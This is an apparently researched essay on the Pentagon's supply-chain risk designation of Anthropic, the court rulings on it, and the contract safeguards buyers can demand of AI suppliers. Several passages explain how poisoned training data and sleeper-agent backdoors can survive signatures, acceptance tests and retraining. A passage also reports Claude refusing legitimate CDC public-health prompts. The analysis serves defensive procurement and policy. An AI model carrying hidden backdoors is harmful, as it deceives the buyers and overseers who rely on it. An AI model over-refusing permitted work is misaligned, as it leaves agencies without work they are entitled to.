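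A developer can restrict a model's use by contract or by training the model to refuse. If the limit is only in the contract, the model will still do the work for a customer who breaks the agreement.

Lin found that the usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. The commercial version of Claude has more protections, including training that shapes its behaviour and software that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity. Claude Gov had some of these, but its monitoring software could not interfere with the model's work. It only recorded risk scores, which Anthropic could not see.

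The record does contain one case of Claude refusing government work. In 2025 the commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. An agency that studies dangerous diseases probably asks many questions that a public chatbot's safeguards treat as suspicious. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model suitable for the CDC. Lin found no evidence that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or careless, or that it was unhappy with the solution. Her order does not distinguish between refusals by the model and blocks by the software around it.

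There is evidence that a commercial product refused a civilian agency's requests and that a contract forbade two military uses, but Lin's order records no refusal of a military request by Claude Gov. The appeals court nevertheless linked contractual limits to model refusals. In a passage quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". That worry is a prediction about what Anthropic might do in a later model. The CDC's experience supports the idea that Anthropic's safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it is weak evidence that the company would secretly train its two contractual limits into a military model.

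### The two definitions

Both laws define a supply-chain risk by listing who might cause it, what they might do and what would happen to the technology.

| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cause the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
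| Effect on the technology | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "degrade" its function, use or operation | Surveil, deny, disrupt or otherwise "manipulate" its function, use or operation |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Information technology products that agencies buy |

An adversary who subverts a system must be hostile in some sense, but "any person" could include a loyal supplier, and people can manipulate a product, such as a camera or a crane, with no bad purpose. However, courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Read that way, "otherwise manipulate" would mean something comparable to sabotage. A supporter of the broader reading can reply that Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and would not have needed the word if every item already implied malice.

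The history of both laws favours the narrower reading. Congress passed what became Section 3252 because it worried that a global technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attacks on its networks. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". FASCSA grew out of the Kaspersky ban. But Congress chose broader wording in 2018 than it had used before, and a court that gives most weight to the text can treat the change as deliberate.

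### Judge Lin's ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the Section 3252 designation was unlawful. She held that the statute covers covert acts and hacking, not a position a supplier takes openly in contract talks. The government argued that Anthropic's public criticism and its questions about the military operation suggested it might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way. Lin found no "articulable basis" for that fear. She reasoned that a supplier doesn't become an adversary of the United States by asking awkward questions or being stubborn about terms.

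The government's technical case had also changed during the lawsuit. It began with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied with sworn evidence that a model's weights do not change once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it, and that Anthropic cannot then access, alter or shut it down. An update requires Anthropic to train a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test that model, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

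The government did not contest this evidence. On 17 March Michael had told the court it was reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government was arguing that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version of Claude.

That argument is much better than the original one. Anthropic's own research on sleeper agents, among other work, has shown that a developer can train a model to behave in ways that ordinary testing misses, so controlling installation does not by itself protect the Pentagon. But the government gave Lin no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would fail to catch such changes, and it did not allege any tampering after an audit of the Claude models already in use. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI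 model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Any developer could poison an update, and Lin concluded that the only factor specific to Anthropic was the government's loss of "trust" in it.

She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Michael's memo was dated one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The law also requires the secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, but none of them discussed such measures.

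Lin also ruled for Anthropic on two constitutional claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech. In his memo, Michael had cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. On the second claim, she found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the designation. She relied partly on an August ruling by the appeals court in Washington, which had required the same for Hesai, a Chinese company on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

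Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and she ruled in favour of some agencies that had taken no final action. She also stressed that the Pentagon may use ordinary means to stop buying Claude and may choose any supplier it likes.

### The appeals court's ruling

Anthropic challenged the FASCSA designation directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it while considering the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing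 in May.

Judges Katsas and Rao ruled for the government on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The central question was whether Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that this training does manipulate Claude's design and operation in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the definition has no general requirement of bad motive. Anthropic had argued that words such as "sabotage" and "maliciously" implied such a requirement for every item in the definition's list.

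Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", according to RedState. But because the company trains its restrictions in on purpose, he considered the manipulation a "certainty" as well as a risk. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern. It cited government users whose tasks Claude had not performed, and the overseas operation, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as expected. Lin had treated the same episode as a question that Amodei had already answered.

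The majority rejected the constitutional claims too. It held that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and let the company contest the decision afterwards. It also held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

The majority wrote that its ruling could stand alongside Lin's because Section 3252 requires an adversary and FASCSA doesn't. That explains the different answers about the definition, but not why Lin found retaliation for speech and the appeals court found a contract dispute when both were judging the same officials in the same week. Lin was also reviewing Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which used openly hostile language and reached far beyond military purchasing. The petitions in Washington concerned only the narrower FASCSA exclusion, which is easier to explain as a purchasing decision.

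Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress passed FASCSA to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not mean it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

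### Military reliability and a supplier's candour

A military has good reason to want certainty about what its equipment will do. Suppose Claude helps an air-defence crew to sort incoming aircraft from missiles. If its developer has trained it to avoid autonomous killing, Claude may have to judge from a few lines of text whether a person is approving each shot, which it cannot check. A mistaken refusal could lead to deaths. Advance testing would cover only the situations the testers had imagined. A limit set only by contract avoids this uncertainty about the model, but officers and lawyers may have to work out during an operation whether the contract allows what they are about to do.

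Another question is who should decide how the military uses AI. The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The institute's Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that it cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who uses AI badly, but they cannot remove Anthropic's management.

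These are strong reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to make that choice. They do less to justify a formal designation, unless ordinary purchasing decisions would fail to keep Claude out of the supply chain. The government argued that they would fail, because a contractor several steps down the chain could still build Claude into a product. Lin answered that Michael's memo had never mentioned this concern and that other rules appeared to deal with risky subcontractors. The rule she gave as an example applies to companies the government has suspended, debarred or proposed for debarment, and it exempts subcontracts for off-the-shelf commercial products. It might therefore not have kept Claude out, so the government's argument deserved a fuller answer. Even so, the Pentagon could have tried a contract clause requiring suppliers to disclose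 or replace Claude in military work.

Anthropic's best argument is that sabotage depends on the buyer not knowing. A customer who reads the restriction before signing can negotiate, test the product or go elsewhere, and the Pentagon had worked under the same two restrictions for some time without calling them a security risk. A developer's warning that its model is not reliable enough to control a weapon is also useful safety information. If such a warning can get a developer excluded, other suppliers have a reason to keep their doubts to themselves. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any "findings or process", and Industry Trade Associations (2026) also filed a brief for Anthropic in the appeals court. Their members sell to the government, so they have an interest in keeping control over their own terms.

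Openness doesn't make a model predictable, however. Training can make a model refuse more than the published policy requires, as the CDC may have discovered. The Pentagon could reasonably believe everything Anthropic told it about its intentions and still be unsure what the model would do. That uncertainty exists with every developer's models, even if the developer accepts an "all lawful uses" term, because accepting the term doesn't remove refusals already in the weights.

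### How far does "otherwise manipulate" reach?

Anthropic's request for a rehearing quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as to "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Software companies routinely arrange and control their products. The law also requires an effect on the product's function, use or operation, but many routine decisions have one. The table applies both courts' readings to some ordinary cases and one case of sabotage, though neither court ruled on most of them.

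| What the supplier does | Section 3252 as Lin read it | FASCSA as the majority read it |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly trains a backdoor into a model for a hostile government | Covered | Covered |
| Openly trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons | Not covered | Covered |
| Issues a security update that removes an old feature a military system still uses | Not covered | Probably covered |
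| Makes software stop working when the customer's licence expires | Not covered | Probably covered |
| Forbids a use by contract, with nothing in the product to enforce it | Not covered | Possibly covered, if the supplier could enforce it in a later version |
| Ships a bug that makes the product crash | Not covered | Probably not covered, because nobody arranged it |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the argument about reliability. An accidental system failure during an attack leaves a commander no better off than a deliberate one, and language models make far more mistakes by accident than by design. If the law were meant to guarantee performance, it would be strange for it to cover a documented refusal but not an undocumented fault.

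The second row matters most for AI. All the big American developers train their models to refuse some dangerous requests, so the definition alone does not distinguish Claude from its competitors. It would also cover the political refusals in Chinese models. DHS could have used this reading to defend part of its DeepSeek order without proving malware or sabotage. The refusals are easy to demonstrate, and under the majority's approach, DeepSeek's reasons for them don't matter.

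An agency head can exclude a supplier whose conduct fits the definition only after finding in writing, as FASCSA requires, that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure would work. Those findings would be hard to justify for a routine update, since the agency could ask for the old feature back or delay installing the new version. The majority also relied on particular facts about Claude, so a later court could limit the ruling to suppliers whose restrictions had already caused trouble for the government.

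How much protection this gives depends on how closely courts examine the findings. The majority accepted the Pentagon's assessment of the danger. According to Anthropic's petition, the majority also excused procedural shortfalls as harmless because a fuller process beforehand "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. That reasoning could excuse almost any missed step when a secretary has firmly made up his mind. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may now be able to use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

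### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the same three judges or by all the court's active judges. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections on notice and response, that the ruling conflicts with the court's own decisions on due process, and that the majority overlooked direct evidence of retaliation.

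Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats. The America First Policy Institute urged the full court to refuse a rehearing, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that could apply to any supplier who designs a product to decline a task.

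The full court had not announced a decision by 20 November. On that day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the judges could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

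In California, the government had appealed in April against Lin's temporary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the Washington court ruled. National Law Review's analysis of the Washington ruling reported no further action in the California case after Lin made her injunction permanent. The permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the Section 3252 designation and Hegseth's wider ban, so defence contractors can use Claude in their commercial business. They must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work because the FASCSA designation remains in force.

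## What can a buyer demand short of a ban?

An agency head must rule out less intrusive measures before using FASCSA, and these are mostly contract terms. A buyer can ask where a model came from, test it before paying, control when it changes and keep a second supplier ready. None of these covers every risk, and some help mainly after something has gone wrong.

| Condition | What it helps against | What it leaves |
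|---|---|---|
| AI bill of materials and dataset records | Undisclosed components | False or incomplete entries; poison inside a listed source |
| Signed weights | Tampering after the developer signs | Anything that training put in earlier |
| Independent acceptance test | Poor work, common refusals, slant that testers ask about | Backdoors with unknown triggers |
| Fixed version | Silent changes after the test | Flaws already present; missed security fixes |
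| Notice of changes | Surprise changes to a hosted service | Changes the supplier conceals or does not notice |
| Disclosure of base model and restrictions | Unwelcome limits and legal exposure | Limits the supplier does not know about or may not reveal |
| Tested replacement supplier | Shut-offs and exclusion orders | Problems that both suppliers share |

### Records of origin

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, is a structured list of the data, models and software that went into an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, which companies already use to check whether a product contains a library with a newly discovered flaw. The eight-nation guidance, in NCSC New Zealand's edition, advises organisations to require both and to look for models whose records list known limitations and the sources of training data.

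The Coalition for Secure AI says the dataset part should contain each source with its exact version and origin, a checksum, the number of tokens, and every cleaning step. It also wants developers to document any earlier model they built on. Such a record for Composer 2 would have named Kimi K2.5, so customers would not have had to wait for an outsider to find this out by intercepting traffic.

A record can include only what its author knows. Cursor could have listed Kimi K2.5 but not the individual documents that Moonshot trained it on. An entry can also be accurate without revealing poisoned data. "Common Crawl, March 2026" would correctly describe a dataset that included 250 poisoned pages. If somebody later found those pages, though, every developer who had recorded using that crawl would know to check.

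### What a valid signature proves

Suppose a contractor slips 250 poisoned documents into a developer's training data on 1 March. Training ends on 1 May. The developer calculates a checksum of the finished weights and signs it with a secret key. In July a buyer downloads the weights, recalculates the checksum and uses the developer's public key to confirm that it matches the signed one.

The buyer now knows that this is the file the developer signed. If someone had altered even one weight in June, the check would have failed. But the backdoor was already in the weights on 1 May, and an untampered file passes the check whether or not its training data was clean:

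P(valid signature | poisoned training) = P(valid signature | clean training) = 1.

The ratio of the two is 1, so a valid signature does not change the odds that the model has a backdoor.

Developers can also sign their work at earlier stages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing each checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) and verifying it before training resumes. This would detect changes made to the stored weights between pretraining and post-training, but not the contractor's tampering, because those documents arrived by the normal route.

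The eight agencies also describe reproducible builds, in which a developer releases the components and instructions so that users can build the product themselves and compare checksums. Unlike a signature, this could show that a particular dataset produced particular weights. The method works for ordinary software, but few buyers could afford to repeat a training run on trillions of tokens. Small differences in the order of the chips' arithmetic would also usually produce slightly different weights, so the checksums might not match even if the developer had been honest.

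### Testing and fixed versions

A contract can make payment depend on tests that the buyer or an outside laboratory chooses. The supplier should not see the tests beforehand, because it could train the model to pass them. NCSC New Zealand's guidance recommends testing at the start and periodically afterwards, and keeping a registry of the versions that passed. A registry helps because a product can keep its name while its weights change. R1 1776, for example, regained some of its censorship when Perplexity compressed it.

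Acceptance tests are good at finding faults that appear often in normal work but, as the detection experiments showed, poor at finding rare triggers. A buyer can reasonably start using a model that passes, but still needs to monitor it.

Given those experiments, some of the agencies' other technical advice looks optimistic. They recommend adversarial training to strengthen a model against poisoned data, but in *Sleeper Agents* this training sometimes taught the model to recognise its backdoor trigger more precisely. They also suggest pruning, compressing or retraining a model to disrupt malicious changes. These methods may break up malware hidden in the weights, but several test backdoors survived far more retraining than most buyers could afford.

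They also suggest training several models on different data and investigating when their answers diverge. Buyers could similarly compare answers from different developers' finished products. However, two models trained on Common Crawl might have learned from the same planted page and give the same false answer.

Fixing the version means the model an agency tested is the one its staff use. With self-hosted weights, the agency can enforce this itself by comparing checksums. With a hosted service, it has to trust the supplier, so a duty to give notice of changes is important. Fixing a version also keeps its faults, so the contract needs a quick process for urgent security fixes.

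### A replacement that works

The agencies list continuity requirements among the terms a contract could include. Naming a second supplier provides little continuity if nobody has tried its product, because prompts and settings written for one model often work badly with another. A buyer can test the replacement by giving it a share of real work every few months.

The replacement also needs a different base model. Suppose each of two suppliers has a 2% chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But if both products use the same base model, and there is a 1% chance that a government bans it that year, the chance of losing both is at least 1%, or 25 times as high. Without an AIBOM, the buyer may not know whether the two products share a base model.

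### Three versions of a US government clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for much of the US government, has tried to put many of these conditions into one standard clause. It published a draft on 6 March 2026, three days after Hegseth signed his determinations against Anthropic, and a second draft on 17 June. It issued a final version on 28 September.

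The March text, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the most demanding. Contractors could use only American AI systems, with no components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities". The government would get a licence for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system could not refuse work because of a supplier's discretionary policies. Within 30 days of winning a contract, contractors would have to disclose every AI system they used. They would also have to disclose whether anyone had modified those systems to comply with foreign or commercial rules. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" demand on Anthropic as background to the draft.

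Two legal analyses describe most of the changes. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) covers the June draft, and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026) covers the final version.

| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | A contractor supplies AI or uses it to perform a contract | A language model processes government data | The government is buying a product in which a language model is a material feature, and its data goes directly to the model or comes from it |
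| Foreign technology | Banned, including components | Contractors must maximise use of US-controlled models; low-risk foreign components allowed | Contractors must maximise use of systems developed and run in the US and protected from foreign control |
| Political neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to comply | Contractors must "ensure" compliance | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
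| Companies further down the chain | The contractor answers for all of them | Separate terms for four roles | Terms pass down to subcontractors that handle government data |

The final clause took effect on 19 October, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It applies to new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can add it to existing contracts. It is a "class deviation", a policy that departs from the published regulation. GSA says it will follow with formal rulemaking and another round of public comment.

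#### What industry objected to

The ban on foreign components was hard to defend technically, because it covered open-source components of otherwise American systems. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement objected to it in *FINAL Comments on Terms for AI* (2026) and proposed sorting uses of AI into tiers, with incidental and supporting uses outside the clause. The coalition's members have a direct interest, since they account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts, according to its later *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026). GSA dropped the ban in June and has since excluded incidental features and most back-office use, which gives the coalition much of what it asked for.

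Contractors also complained that they would be held responsible for companies they could not control. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider complied with every term, although it had obtained the model through a standard, non-negotiable online agreement. Private companies have the same problem when they buy from large developers, and no agency like GSA negotiates for them.

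PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the June draft's duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia also objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. Nvidia, which publishes its own open models, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA largely accepted this, and the terms that contractors pass down now depend on the handling of government data.

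GSA kept an exemption for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. Contractors need not pass foreign-control terms down to these developers, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Developers that publish only weights are not exempt. This distinction fits the evidence on detection, because outsiders can search training data for poison only if they have the data. Its practical effect is less clear, because a developer that only publishes weights never handles the government's data and so may owe nothing under the clause anyway.

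The duty to "maximise" American systems is also vague. It sets no percentage and does not specify how much worse or more expensive an American model must be before a contractor can choose a foreign one. A contractor could probably justify a foreign base model in some cases, but could not be sure the contracting officer would agree.

#### Lawful use after the March draft

Pullin and colleagues report that in June GSA dropped the ban on refusals and replaced the "any lawful purpose" licence with one limited to the purposes of each contract. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports the same change to the licence. But Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) lists "no refusals" among the requirements that survived. Pullin's account is more convincing because it identifies the paragraph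 that replaced the old terms. FedScoop's detailed report on the final clause mentions neither term. The civilian government therefore seems to have dropped from its standard clause a demand like the one that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic.

### Unbiased AI and the defence act

The neutrality terms come from the July 2025 executive order on ideological bias and from memorandum M-26-04, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued that December. The memo tells agencies to ask suppliers of language models for a usage policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report bad outputs. It discourages agencies from demanding the model's weights. A buyer can learn from these documents which limits a developer admits to, but cannot use them to find hidden ones. Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*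 (2026) describes the March draft as turning the order and the budget office's guidance into contract terms.

The final clause drops the list of "unbiased AI principles", but contractors must still supply documents about them on request, and the government can test models for "unsolicited ideological content". In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University welcomed the change, saying it showed how unworkable the original requirement was, but noted that the executive order still binds agencies. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, worried that officials could justify not working with a company by calling content "ideological".

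Her concern is reasonable, but a buyer needs the right to test for political slant, since that is how researchers found the restrictions in Chinese models. It matters a lot whether suppliers can check the government's results. The March draft let GSA keep its questions and methods secret. The June draft required GSA to reveal them if it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor, according to Pullin and colleagues. That was a sensible compromise, because it kept the questions out of training data until a dispute required GSA to disclose them.

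Congress has addressed security more directly for the military. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security (Section 1512). The Pentagon must also write a security framework for contractors that covers supply-chain risks such as data poisoning and tampering, and include it in its contracts (Section 1513). These provisions mainly protect models against outsiders and rogue employees, and do much less about behaviour that a developer trains in on purpose. Congress can revise them in each year's defence act, including the one for fiscal 2027, so contractors have to check the current text.

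### Terms that pull against each other

Under the March draft, a model "must not refuse" work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The draft also required suppliers to keep improving their ability to prevent illegal or prohibited content, and to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that weakened safety guardrails. A supplier would have needed safeguards, but could have breached the contract if one of them led the model to refuse work.

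Suppose an official asks for working code that exploits a flaw in the agency's own network, and the model refuses because its developer trained it to. The refusal seems to break the first rule. But the same paragraph of the draft did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights, which might be the only way to stop the refusal. The two terms are consistent only if the ban covered removable filters and contractual limits but not refusals trained into the weights. On that reading, the draft would have removed the most visible limits but left trained refusals, which are the hardest to predict.

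Privacy and monitoring also conflict. The March draft required "eyes off" handling, which lets a supplier's staff read government data only when strictly necessary. This protects against spying by the supplier, but the supplier will also see fewer signs of a backdoor or an attack. The eight agencies recommend continuous monitoring of inputs and outputs, so a buyer that limits the supplier's access has to do this monitoring itself.

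The final clause requires contractors to disclose, after due diligence, whether a model has changes made at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements. Training a model to satisfy China's public content rules would clearly count. A slant picked up from state media probably would not, because no government asked the developer for it. A secret order from an intelligence agency would count, but the developer could not lawfully reveal it, however the clause was worded.

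### Buying a coding assistant

Suppose a civilian agency is buying a coding assistant for its programmers through GSA. One bidder offers a good product built on what it calls its own model, without naming the base model. The GSA clause applies because the language model is the product's main feature and the agency's code will go straight into it.

The agency should ask about the base model before it awards the contract. If asked only which AI systems it uses, the bidder might give just the product's name, so the agency should ask for every model whose weights or outputs were used to make the product, which covers both retraining and distillation. The bidder may have commercial reasons for secrecy, as Cursor did, but it can answer in confidence. If it refuses, the agency can choose another bidder without accusing anyone of sabotage.

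If a bidder says its product is built on Kimi K2.5, the order against DeepSeek does not apply, but the bidder would have to explain how it had maximised the use of American systems and what it knew about changes made to satisfy Chinese law. If it names DeepSeek, the agency cannot buy the product. If it names an American model, a tester with access to the files can compare the number and size of the layers, and the way the model splits text into tokens, with the published version. Ordinary retraining leaves these unchanged. The comparison would not show whether the model had been distilled from another model's answers.

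Next, the agency tests the assistant on its own kind of work. CrowdStrike's result gives a rough idea of how large the test must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the agency would need about

7.84 × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728) / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

programs for each version of the prompt. Here 7.84 is the standard multiplier for those two error rates. Ten variations and a baseline would require about 4,500 programs, and more if the agency adjusted for making ten comparisons. Software can check that many for common flaws in a reasonable time, but the agency still has to guess which variations matter.

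Because the test can miss a backdoor, the agency also runs the assistant on isolated machines, allows connections only to approved software libraries, and requires a person to review code before it goes into use. These controls also catch accidental errors, so they probably do more for the agency's security than any document the bidder could supply.

The final GSA clause gives the supplier seven days to report a material change that weakens safeguards or accuracy, so staff could use the altered model for a week before hearing about it. The agency should also ask for a term from the March draft, under which suppliers would try to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change. It could repeat its tests during that month. It should also specify that any change of base model counts as major.

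Now suppose that a year later the government excludes the developer of the base model. Under an order like the one against DeepSeek, the supplier would have to report the product within three business days of identifying it, as The Legal 500 explains. With an AIBOM, the supplier can identify it in minutes, and the agency can move its programmers to the replacement it has been testing. Without one, the supplier may have to ask a model provider that never agreed to provide this information. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) warns that contractors who build on other companies' models may depend on those companies for this kind of information.

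The supplier might also have lied about the base model. A contractor that knowingly makes false statements to get paid can be liable under the US False Claims Act for three times the government's loss. The law gives an American supplier a strong reason to check its answers, but it has much less effect on a foreign developer that published its weights for free and never signed a contract.
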